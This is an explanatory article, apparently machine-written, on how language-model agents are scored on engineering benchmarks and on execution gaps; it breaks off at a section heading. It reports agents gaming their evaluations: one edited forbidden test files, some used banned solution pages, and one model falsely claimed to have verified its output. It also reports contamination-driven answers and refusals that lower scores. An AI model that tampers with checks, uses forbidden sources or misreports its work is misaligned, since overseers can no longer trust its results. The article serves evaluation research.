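# Benchmarks of language-model agents on complex engineering tasks and what they show about execution gaps

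## What an execution gap is and where the claim came from

An agent is a language model that repeatedly runs a command or calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. It can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, for hours if the computing budget allows. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. Many of the harder benchmarks consist of engineering work, such as repairing software, training a model to a target accuracy or rebuilding the experiments in a published paper.

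An execution gap is the difference between what an agent can propose or write and what it carries through to a correct, working result. In mid-2025, a position paper used low scores on five engineering benchmarks to argue that this gap was the main thing keeping AI systems from doing science on their own. Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks, and the term covers three different problems that can occur separately.

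### How an agent benchmark produces a score

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. In one competition, the agent has to predict taxi fares in New York. It receives the competition's description and a set of past rides with their fares, and it must submit a file of predicted fares for other rides. It works for up to 24 hours in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no damage, with one graphics processor. It can check the file's format with a validation tool, but not the accuracy of its predictions. Afterwards, the grading code compares the predictions with the true fares and works out where the entry would have ranked among the human ones. The true fares are the hidden tests, which are checks that decide the score and that the agent cannot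 see or run while it works. The main measure is the medal rate, the share of competitions in which the entry would have earned at least a bronze medal. In a competition with more than a thousand teams, that means finishing in the top 10%.

A model works within a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, prompts and memory, and the choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds. It won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, which was built for Kaggle problems, 4.4% with the general-purpose OpenHands, and 0.8% with MLAB. AIDE did better partly because it keeps prompting the model to improve its entry, whereas the other two tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, a 2026 paper, also found large differences between scaffolds running the same base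 model. A benchmark score therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model. It also depends on the time allowed. With 100 hours instead of 24, GPT-4o in AIDE went from 8.7% to 11.8%.

It also matters how many tries the agent gets. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. A best-of-k score counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, with the grader choosing the best one afterwards. Chan and colleagues estimate it from n recorded runs of a task, c of them successful, as

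$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and then average over tasks. The fraction is the chance that k runs drawn from the n are all failures. Suppose an agent wins a medal in 4 of 16 runs at one competition. Its pass@1 there is 25%, and its pass@8 is about 96%. In the actual experiment OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model they tried, scored 16.9% at pass@1 and 34.1% at pass@8. The higher figure shows what is within the model's reach. A user who has no hidden answers to choose with gets something closer to the lower one.

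Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, can raise a score without any gain in skill. It is a concern with Kaggle because people post winning solutions publicly. Chan and colleagues require that predictions come from a separate trained model rather than the agent's own memory, and they disqualify code that is more than 60% similar to a leading public solution. An agent that had learned the winning approach from its training data could still satisfy both rules.

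Reward hacking is raising the score without doing the intended work. In *ML-Dev-Bench*, Padigela, Shah and Juyal (2025) gave agents broken code to debug. An agent running Gemini 2.0 Flash often edited the test files, although the instructions forbade it. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) searched the logs of 646 runs and set the score to zero for the 10 in which the agent had used banned web pages. The banned pages included the original authors' code.

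*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reduces these concerns to two conditions. Task validity means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, so an agent that copies a solution violates it. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a success if and only if the agent completed the task, which no longer holds if the agent tampers with a test.

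### The argument of the 2025 position paper

By early 2025 several groups had built what they called AI scientists, systems that take a research question, come up with an idea, run experiments and write a paper. Reviewers had accepted a few of these papers at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR and at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics. *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability* (Zhu, Xie et al., 2025) disputed the conclusion some people drew, that a human-level AI scientist might be close.

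They define an AI scientist as a system that can, on its own, both formulate scientific ideas and carry out the procedures that verify or falsify them. This excludes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because people choose the questions. It also excludes systems that only propose ideas. In their view, current systems already formulate ideas well, and "the fundamental bottleneck" is carrying out the procedures that test them. They call the difference between these two abilities the implementation gap. It includes failures to plan, code, debug, check results and improve on them.

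Zhu and colleagues offer three lines of evidence. First, among papers on AI scientists, those that only generate ideas outnumber those that also implement them, even though the implementing papers average more citations (25.0 versus 10.3). They infer that researchers would do more implementation if it were not so hard. Second, an automated reviewer found experimental weaknesses in all 28 AI-written papers it reviewed. The third, and most important to their argument, is a table of benchmark scores in which models came close to the maximum on short coding exercises but scored far lower on tasks closer to research.

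Two of the five benchmarks in the table are MLE-bench and ML-Dev-Bench. ML-Dev-Bench is a set of 30 everyday machine-learning jobs, such as preparing a dataset or fixing a training script. In PaperBench, the agent rebuilds the experiments of a machine-learning paper from scratch. *SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) requires much less code: the agent writes a single function, described in a paper, inside an existing repository. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) provides the original code and data, and the agent has to get the code running and answer questions about its output.

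| Benchmark | Score in the position paper | Model and scaffold | What the percentage counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 16.9% | o1-preview with AIDE | Attempts that would have earned a medal | Chan and colleagues |
| PaperBench | 26.0% | o1 with IterativeAgent, 36 hours | Weighted share of rubric items satisfied | Starace and colleagues |
| SciReplicate-Bench | 39.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Sci-Reproducer | Functions that pass every test case | Xiang and colleagues |
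| CORE-Bench | 55.56% | GPT-4o with CORE-Agent | Tasks with every question answered correctly, middle difficulty | Siegel and colleagues |
| ML-Dev-Bench | 50.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with OpenHands | Tasks that pass a yes-or-no check | Padigela and colleagues |

The models behind these figures all date from 2024 or early 2025, and none is near the frontier in late 2026.

### What the five percentages can bear

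The scores do not show that Kaggle competitions are the hardest tasks and reproduction the easiest, because each benchmark uses a different unit and a different bar for success. An agent could score 26% on PaperBench without completely replicating a single paper, since the score includes partial credit. The 50% on ML-Dev-Bench means that an agent finished 15 of 30 tasks, including some as simple as downloading a dataset.

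Even within one benchmark, an agent's score can depend heavily on what counts as success. In the same set of MLE-bench runs, o1-preview submitted a valid entry 82.8% of the time, beat the median human entry 29.4% of the time and won a medal 16.9% of the time. The position paper uses the medal rate, which is a fair measure of whether agents match strong competitors. But an agent that trains a sound model and narrowly misses a medal has not failed to execute.

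The CORE-Bench figure depends just as much on which difficulty level is cited. At the middle level, Siegel and colleagues give the agent a Dockerfile (a recipe that rebuilds the software environment) and instructions for running it, so the agent mostly has to run a command and find the right numbers in the output. Their main table lists 57.78% for this level, which differs from the position paper's 55.56% by one task in 45. At the hardest level, the agent must install the software and work out the command itself, and the same agent scored 21.48%. This level is closest to what a researcher faces, and citing it would have helped the position paper's case.

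It is hard to tell from a SciReplicate-Bench score whether the agent, the paper or the test is at fault. Zhu and colleagues read the result as a failure to turn understanding into working code, and Xiang and colleagues do report that models understood the logic of the algorithms much better than they implemented it. But they also found that the papers often left out details the code depended on, such as a batch size or a guard against division by zero. When they supplied the missing information, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 22% to 47%. Two other models gained only 4 or 5 points, so omissions are far from a full explanation. A correct function can also fail because it computes something slightly differently from the reference code, which is a lapse in outcome validity rather than a failure by the agent.

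The position paper's introduction also mistakenly gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's PaperBench score as 1.8%, when it was 21.0%. The 1.8% is one component of that score, as a later section of the position paper makes clear. Starace and colleagues grade three kinds of requirement: whether the submitted code looks correct, whether it runs when they start it on a fresh machine, and whether its output matches the original paper's results. Weighted by importance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 35.4% of the first kind, 1.8% of the second and 0.7% of the third. The later section also mixes models, comparing o1's 43.4% for writing code with Claude's 1.8% for running it.

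The corrected comparison still supports the position paper and is probably its best evidence. Within a single model, most of what looked right in the code failed when run. Some of that drop comes from the task itself, since people who had or were working towards machine-learning doctorates also dropped steeply, from 72.4% for writing code to 20.4% for running it and 8.9% for matching results. Their code score was about 3.5 times their running score, compared with close to 20 times for Claude and about 6 times for o1 with 36 hours. The groups are not strictly comparable, because the human figures are the best of three attempts on only three papers. Still, it seems safe to say that agents of that period lost more between writing and running than experts did, and that a benchmark reporting only the agents' scores would exaggerate the difference.

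### The 28 papers and the citation count

The review's finding of "experimental weakness" in all 28 AI-written papers is much less informative than it sounds. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they reviewed only what five teams had made public. This probably makes the systems look better than they are, because people tend to publish their better output. The small numbers are a bigger problem. The top-rated system, Zochi, averaged 4.63 on a ten-point scale where 6 is acceptable, but that average is based on only two papers.

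DeepReviewer-14B, a language model trained to write peer reviews, did all the grading. *DeepReview* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the model, and all four of its authors also co-wrote the position paper. The win rates it reports for the model, 88.21% and 80.20%, are against two other language models. That matters more because model-written reviews seem to have a slant relevant to the question. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research showing that, compared with expert reviews, they dwell on technical validity and pay too little attention to novelty. A reviewer with that slant will find experimental faults in most papers. The list of defects doesn't include human papers for comparison, so nobody can tell how unusual 28 out of 28 is.

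The same reviewer also raised concerns about novelty in 25 of the papers and about writing in 26. If its judgment is good enough to establish that the experiments were weak, it also establishes that the ideas were weak, which the position paper did not set out to show.

A more serious problem is that the ratings do not mainly measure execution. Six of the 28 papers came from CycleResearcher, a system that the position paper's appendix lists among work without experiments. The automated reviewer gave those six papers an average of 3.75, higher than the averages for both versions of the AI Scientist (3.35 and 2.33), which the appendix lists among work with experiments.

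The published citation totals and averages imply about 21 papers without implementation and 13 with it, and one highly cited paper can shift an average over 13. Implementation papers could be scarce simply because they take longer and cost more to produce, for people as well as for machines.

### Three gaps under one name

Zhu and colleagues had in mind the gap between an idea and the experiment that carries it out. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) likewise treats execution as the stage that separates systems that help with ideas from systems that carry research forward. Showing that execution is the bottleneck, however, requires knowing that the ideas were worth executing. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) tested this with human researchers instead of agents. Forty-three experts carried out randomly assigned ideas, some written by experts and some by a language model, and reviewers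 scored the ideas before execution and the finished projects afterward. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the model's ideas started ahead on expected effectiveness, at 6.00 against 4.83, and ended behind, at 4.13 against 4.78. The study shows that the early lead was not real, but not that the model's ideas were worse, because the final difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point. Poor execution is unlikely to explain the result, since the researchers changed only details of the experiments, about three per project, and left the proposed algorithms alone. Part of what looks like an execution gap therefore lies in the ideas. This also counts against an alternative that Zhu and colleagues mention at the end of their paper,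 in which models supply ideas and people do the experiments, because the study came close to testing that arrangement and the model's ideas gained nothing from it.

More recent work suggests that the weak point has moved to deciding what to do once the code runs. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), a report on four attempts at autonomous research, describes a system whose code ran but which went on to test its hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below the established benchmark, making any comparison meaningless. By July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found that agents could debug their programs, manage graphics processors and run heavy experiments without help, but still fell short of producing a good conference paper. When results went against their hypotheses, they struggled to find new approaches and did not abandon failing ones.

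One execution gap lies between writing code and getting a correct result. The agent is given the idea, and the question is whether its program does what it should. PaperBench measures this most directly, through the drop from plausible code to running code to matching results. ML-Dev-Bench shows a related pattern in the same generation of models. Its best agent completed all three dataset tasks and five of six training tasks, but none of the six tasks that required improving a model's performance by repeated experiment. Padigela and colleagues also saw an agent handle a dataset correctly as a separate task, then get the same step wrong inside a longer training job. A low score on a long task may therefore come from steps the agent can do correctly in isolation.

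An agent can finish the work, pass every check available to it and still deliver something that fails elsewhere. People do this too. Kaggle shows competitors a public leaderboard while they work but ranks them on a private one, and Chan and colleagues grade against the private one because they found that entries sometimes overfit the public one. The problem is more serious when the agent can access the scoring itself. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) found shortcuts of this sort in trial runs on ordinary research repositories, so its final design keeps the test data away from the agent and has a separate evaluator compute the score with standard code rather than the agent's. Another program then checks the record of each run for signs of gaming, because a hidden test can show that a solution does not hold up, but not whether the agent honestly overfit the visible cases or deliberately gamed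 them.

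## Repository tasks graded by tests and by professionals

SWE-bench, released in 2023, grades an agent's repair by reusing the tests that came with the human repair, since programmers normally write tests for their own software. AI companies began routinely quoting SWE-bench scores when they released models. OpenAI has since advised against relying on the benchmark's best-known version, and later against the replacement it had recommended. Builders of newer benchmarks either write new tasks or have professionals judge whether they would accept the work.

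### From a bug report to a graded task

A repository holds a project's code and the history of its changes. When someone finds a fault in an open-source project, they describe it in an issue. A programmer proposes a fix in a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they approve it. SWE-bench tasks come from issues and merged pull requests in 12 Python projects. The research group Epoch AI notes that the builders kept only pull requests that also changed the project's tests, because those tests are needed for grading.

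One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its login function queried the database even when it had received no username. The human fix added two lines that make the function stop at once if the username or password is missing. Going by the account in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a fix like this becomes a task as follows:

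1. The builders take the repository as it stood just before the fix.
2. They split the pull request into the code change, which serves as the reference solution or "gold patch", and the tests that came with it.
3. They sort the tests into two groups. Tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code check the repair itself. Tests that pass on both check that the repair broke nothing else.
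4. The agent receives the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests, and edits the code.
5. The grading program runs both groups of tests on the edited code. The agent has solved the task only if every test passes.

A patch that passes the tests has fixed the fault in the situations they cover and left the other tested behaviour intact. It may still fail in untested situations, duplicate code that exists elsewhere in the project, or ignore the project's conventions so badly that no maintainer would merge it.

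A correct patch can also fail the tests. In a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the issue. An agent that fixes the fault but picks a different name fails. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover all three issues that the original pull request fixed, but the agent sees only one of them.

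The tasks are also small. In a sample that the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) examined, the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. Agents spend most of their effort finding the right place to edit in a large codebase. A high score is weak evidence that an agent can do work in which many steps depend on each other.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Because of faults like these, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500, which it published in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024). According to METR, the best models solved 40 to 52% of the issues in early 2025. By February 2026 the record was 80.9%, but it had risen only six points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected the models' limitations.

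OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious defects in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution could lack, as in the pylint case. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned, as in the SymPy case. The remaining defective problems had various other faults.

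About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are defective. An agent that solved every sound problem and none of the defective ones would score about 84%. The best models, at 80.9%, therefore had very little left to gain from better programming, and a model that scored much higher would probably be relying on something other than skill.

OpenAI found signs of this. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, also from Django, needs a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem statement does not explicitly require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and it added the parameter because it expected hidden tests to check for new behaviour.

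To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some tasks. Given a fragment of the issue about the missing username, GPT-5.2 supplied the same condition that the human programmer had added. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check the worst cases for leaks.

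This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the material, but it does not show how many points contamination added to any score. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark anyway, and Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its tasks also come from the history of real repositories, some of them private, but they involve adding features and generally take longer. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and two separate reviews examined them. In one, agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five human engineers reviewed each task, and 249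 were judged broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Only about 70% of the benchmark's tasks are sound, so the leading model, which scored 80.3%, must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Some of those passes are easy to explain, because one type of defect is a test that checks too little and accepts an incomplete fix. Others could come from lucky guesses about unstated requirements, or from contamination, which OpenAI found to be rarer and milder than on SWE-bench Verified. The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% surely reflects a large improvement in the models, but the last ten points or so mean little.

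### Newly written tasks and continual repair

For DeepSWE, the company Datacurve wrote 113 new tasks for 91 active repositories in five programming languages, instead of taking tasks from the repositories' public history. It never submitted the solutions to the projects, so they are unlikely to be in a model's training data. According to Epoch AI, each task has a hand-written program that checks what the software does rather than how the agent built it. This should prevent the pylint problem. Agents work without internet access, and every configuration on the public leaderboard uses the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and attempts the full set four times.

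OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1 (InfoQ, 2026). This score is comparable with the public leaderboard only if OpenAI also used mini-SWE-agent. It suggests that similar scores on SWE-bench Pro were not mainly due to contamination, since DeepSWE's tasks are newly written and much less likely to be contaminated.

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. The agent gets a command line inside a container, an isolated copy of a computer system, and has to leave the system in a required state. Tasks include configuring servers, training models, recovering data and writing programs. In one task, the agent builds a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. Hidden tests compare the replacement's answers with the original's and then time it. To pass, it must be at least 5,000 times faster on average.

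In *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw, Carlini and colleagues, 2026), every agent tested scored below 65% on the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some of those failures were caused by faults in the tasks. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) announced repairs to 28 of them. Nine relied on outside software that had changed since the team built the tasks, and eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. In another, the instructions specified one database language and the tests required a different one. After the repairs, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold improved by 12.1%, the largest gain of any pair of model and scaffold tested.

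The repaired version, 2.1, soon became too easy. By October 2026, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.6%, GPT-6 Astra at 87.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 85.8%, all using the Terminus 2 scaffold. Version 3.0, released in July, has 74 harder tasks. In its launch post, the Terminal-Bench team reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0.

Version 4.0 followed in August with 66 tasks. The Terminal-Bench team gave every task an eight-hour limit, repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that all the latest models always solved and two whose solutions had become public. Fable 5 rose to 44.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 34.4% to 37.3%. Both kept the same scaffolds, so a good part of Fable 5's gain probably came from the changes to the benchmark.

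Version 4.1 keeps the same 66 tasks but updates the programs that check them, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. Under the team's numbering scheme, such a change means regrading old runs rather than repeating them. Regrading is possible because the agent's files go to a separate container for checking, which also makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the tests.

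| Benchmark | Score | Model (and scaffold) | Who ran or published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 80.3% | Best frontier model before the audit | OpenAI |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, via InfoQ |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.6% | Claude Opus 5.5 (Terminus 2) | Vals AI |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 64.8% | Claude Opus 5.5 (Claude Code) | Leaderboard published by Snorkel AI |
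| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 58.2% | GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | Leaderboard published by Snorkel AI |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 67.2% | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 71.2% | Copilot Fusion | List published by Snorkel AI |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 65.8% | Claude Opus 5.5; Claude Fable 5.2 | List published by Snorkel AI |

The order of the leading models on version 4.0 is not very informative. With 66 tasks, one task is worth 1.5 points, and the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* gives margins of about three points either way. Opus 5.5 leads Claude Sonnet 5.5 there by 3.0 points, or two tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro is first in Artificial Analysis' runs, at 67.2%, but third in the list in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, at 60.9%. The version 4.1 scores also come from that list.

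Scaffolds can cause differences of the same size. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) compares two scores for GPT-5.5 on version 2.1. OpenAI reported 88.0%, and Anthropic got about 81% with mini-SWE-agent. One company's seven-point lead over another could therefore disappear if the same laboratory ran both models.

### Where the agents fail

A pass rate does not show which step failed. In two benchmarks that predate the newest models, the main obstacle was getting software set up and running rather than programming itself. *GitTaskBench* (2025) requires an agent to use an existing repository to complete a practical task, and more than half of the failures came from steps such as setting up the environment and installing dependencies. *ABC-Bench* (2026) requires an agent to write server-side code and get the service running. The best agent scored 63.2% at pass@1, and the bottleneck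 was configuration and deployment.

This execution gap is narrower than the one Zhu and colleagues meant in their position paper. An agent may know how to solve the problem and write correct code, yet fail because two libraries need incompatible versions of a third. Such failures matter a great deal for experimental work, which usually begins with getting somebody else's code to run. They also reflect a lack of practical experience with software more than a lack of scientific ability, so they should become less common as companies train models on this kind of work.

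Execution gaps have shrunk for some models and not for others. *Fable 5.1 on Frontier Coding Tasks*, by Snorkel AI, a company that sells training and evaluation data, compares two 2026 models on a private set of terminal tasks. Claude Opus 5 passed 67% of attempts at build and dependency tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed only 18%, although the two were level on general software engineering and Fable 5.1 was slightly ahead on debugging. The categories are very small (debugging has four tasks), so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But if execution were a single ability, it would be hard to explain why a model that can debug well still fails at installation.

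Snorkel AI's explanation is that Fable 5.1 does best when something in the environment can prove it wrong. A failing test or a simulator's score gives the model a reason to revise its work, but a misconfigured build may produce no error until the final check. This is plausible and would also explain why setup caused so much trouble in the two older benchmarks, but Snorkel AI did not test it, for instance by adding error messages to the build tasks.

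When Fable 5.1 finished a task but failed it, it had typically passed 94% of the individual tests. In some of those runs, it claimed to have checked its output against the specification in five named areas when it had checked nothing. In others, it verified the easy properties carefully but only sampled the difficult ones. Many other runs ended partway through, often after Fable 5.1 broke the terminal session by writing a large file through it. The work was usually close to correct at that point.

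Agents now run out of time less often. The Terminal-Bench team reports that frontier models rarely or never reach version 4.0's eight-hour limit, and that most remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceed the permitted length. A refusal lowers the score just as a bug does, even though the agent may have been able to do the task.

For the strongest agents, the typical failure on these tasks seems to have shifted from getting started to finishing properly. The evidence is limited because Snorkel AI's tasks differ from those in GitTaskBench and ABC-Bench, and its detailed account of failures covers mainly one model. This weakness matters more in longer projects, such as those in FrontierSWE and SWE-Marathon, because an unchecked mistake has more time to do damage.

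### Whether maintainers would merge a passing patch

METR checked how well the tests in SWE-bench substitute for a maintainer's decision about a patch. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked in GitHub as they normally would and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR told them that the patches had passed an automated check and asked them to overlook missing tests, which made their standard more lenient than usual.

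METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68%.

This is the natural reply to anyone who says that AI patches pass the tests but are not good enough to use: plenty of human patches would not survive a second review either. METR built the reply into its measure. Suppose reviewers accept a share $a$ of the patches that deserve merging and never accept one that does not. If a share $m$ of an agent's patches deserve merging, the share they accept is $am$, so

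$$m = \frac{\text{share accepted}}{a}.$$

METR takes $a$ to be 0.68. An agent whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time then gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even with this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than the automated ones, and the difference was 34.9 points without it. These figures imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and about 23% also satisfied the maintainers. The maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the AI patches that had passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

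The size of the adjusted gap is uncertain beyond METR's margin of error, which leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human patches. That rate rests on only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since these were already part of their project. That would make the human baseline too high and the AI patches look relatively worse. On the other hand, if reviewers sometimes accept patches they should not, the formula overstates how many AI patches deserve merging. None of these problems seems large enough to remove the gap.

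The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas most human programmers revise their work after a reviewer comments, so METR was comparing a model's first draft with a person's final version. Many rejections were for code quality, such as verbose code or failure to follow a project's standards, and METR thinks that better prompting could fix much of this. METR says it is not claiming that the models were incapable of passing review.

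Maintainers rejected other patches for more serious problems. Some broke unrelated code, and some did not fix the reported fault despite passing every test. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor but produced more patches with faults in their core function, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 produced substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

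Tests can also understate ability, as OpenAI's audits found, and in principle this could cancel out the overstatement. METR looked for correct patches that the tests had wrongly failed and found them in only one of 27 issues. This result conflicts less with OpenAI's 59.4% than it seems to, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect to find broken tests. Across the benchmark, for models up to late 2025, test pass rates overstated how much of the work was ready to use.

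METR also found that scores from maintainers were improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores, but it considers this weak evidence. Among only the models that held the record when they were released, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Writing the maintainers' standards into the grade

FrontierCode has maintainers write down in advance what they would look for in a patch, because having them read every patch from every new model would be expensive. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 open-source developers to build tasks from repositories they maintain, and they spent over 40 hours on each task. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the second version, which was released in October 2026 and has 132 tasks, including security fixes and performance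 improvements.

Each task has a list of weighted criteria. Some are blocking, so a solution that fails to meet them scores zero, however good the rest is. Otherwise, it gets the weighted total. Compared with the previous version, tasks have 43% more blocking criteria and the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
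| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Cognition published these scores, which use each model's best reasoning setting. Each score is an average across solutions, not the share of patches a maintainer would merge. Opus 5.5 averaged 45.5%, and no solution can score above 100%, so at least 45.5% of its solutions cleared the blocking criteria. The actual share is probably higher, because some of those solutions will have lost points on the other criteria. The harder version also separates the models much better. Opus 5.5 lost 9 points and Kimi K3 lost more than 26, although the two had been fairly close on the easier version.

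Cognition argues that most coding benchmarks measure how well a model follows a detailed specification. For example, the instructions for the NetworkX task in Terminal-Bench state both the correctness check and the required speed. A real user might report a fault in only one part of the program and expect a good programmer to notice the same fault in a similar part and fix both. FrontierCode has criteria for this behavior, which Cognition calls thoroughness.

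This is close to what OpenAI counted as a defect in SWE-bench Pro, where hidden tests enforced requirements missing from the instructions. The difference is whether a competent programmer could work out the requirement from the code and the request. A programmer who searched the code could find a second copy of a bug, but couldn't guess the name `get_annotation`. Some requirements fall in between, so a model's FrontierCode score depends partly on which ones the maintainers considered fair to enforce. Their judgment is still a better basis for grading than whatever tests happened to come with an old pull request.

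The preparation also produced more evidence that human work falls short of these standards. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project had merged, often because reviewers had found subtle errors in the merged version. One was a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project. Human programmers would therefore not score 100% on FrontierCode with their original patches, so the gap between Opus 5.5's 45.5% and a perfect score does not measure how far the model is from a working maintainer.

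FrontierCode also needs protection against agents that look up the answer. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, which includes its own runs of FrontierCode 2.0, scores an attempt zero if a scanner and a language model find that the agent accessed prohibited solution material. Terminal-Bench allows internet access and relies partly on telling agents not to search for solutions. Its team calls this "surprisingly effective", though the team later had to remove two tasks with public solutions.

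Depending on the benchmark, Opus 5.5's score could be taken as strong evidence that the execution gap is large or that it has closed. The model gets 87.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 64.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0. Snorkel AI also lists scores of 39.3% on Senior SWE-bench, which consists of senior-level engineering tasks, and 16.6% on SWE-bench CLI, which involves changes across several files.

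### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) also applies a professional standard to finished work outside software. Agents were given real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including three-dimensional modelling, architecture, graphic design and animation. Human reviewers compared each agent's work with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's was at least as good. The client needs something that opens correctly, is complete and looks right, so an agent cannot succeed with only a good plan or a plausible file.

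The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, up from a record of 4.17%, according to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), a machine-written Chinese newsflash about an update from the Center for AI Safety. The improvement was most visible in jewellery design, two-dimensional animation and architectural drawings.

The best score on the index rose more than sixfold in eight months. Automated tests do not decide the score, so this rise is much faster than one would expect if agents had only learned to pass such tests. It also weakens the argument that low scores on realistic work are evidence of a lasting inability to execute. In October 2025, the index could have been some of the best support for that argument.

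Even so, Fable 5 fell short of the freelancer in 83.9% of the projects. It is harder to judge how far Fable 5 is from a typical professional, because a client chose and paid each freelancer for that particular job. A second freelancer with the same brief would presumably sometimes do worse than the first, just as maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches their own projects had already merged.

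## Projects lasting hours or days, and how success changes with length

Agents succeed less often as projects get longer. This could be because they lose track of long work, or just because a longer project has more steps to get wrong. The difference matters for experimental work. If agents make too many small errors, better models should fix the problem, but if their own earlier work causes later failures, they may need a different way of working.

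### How small errors add up

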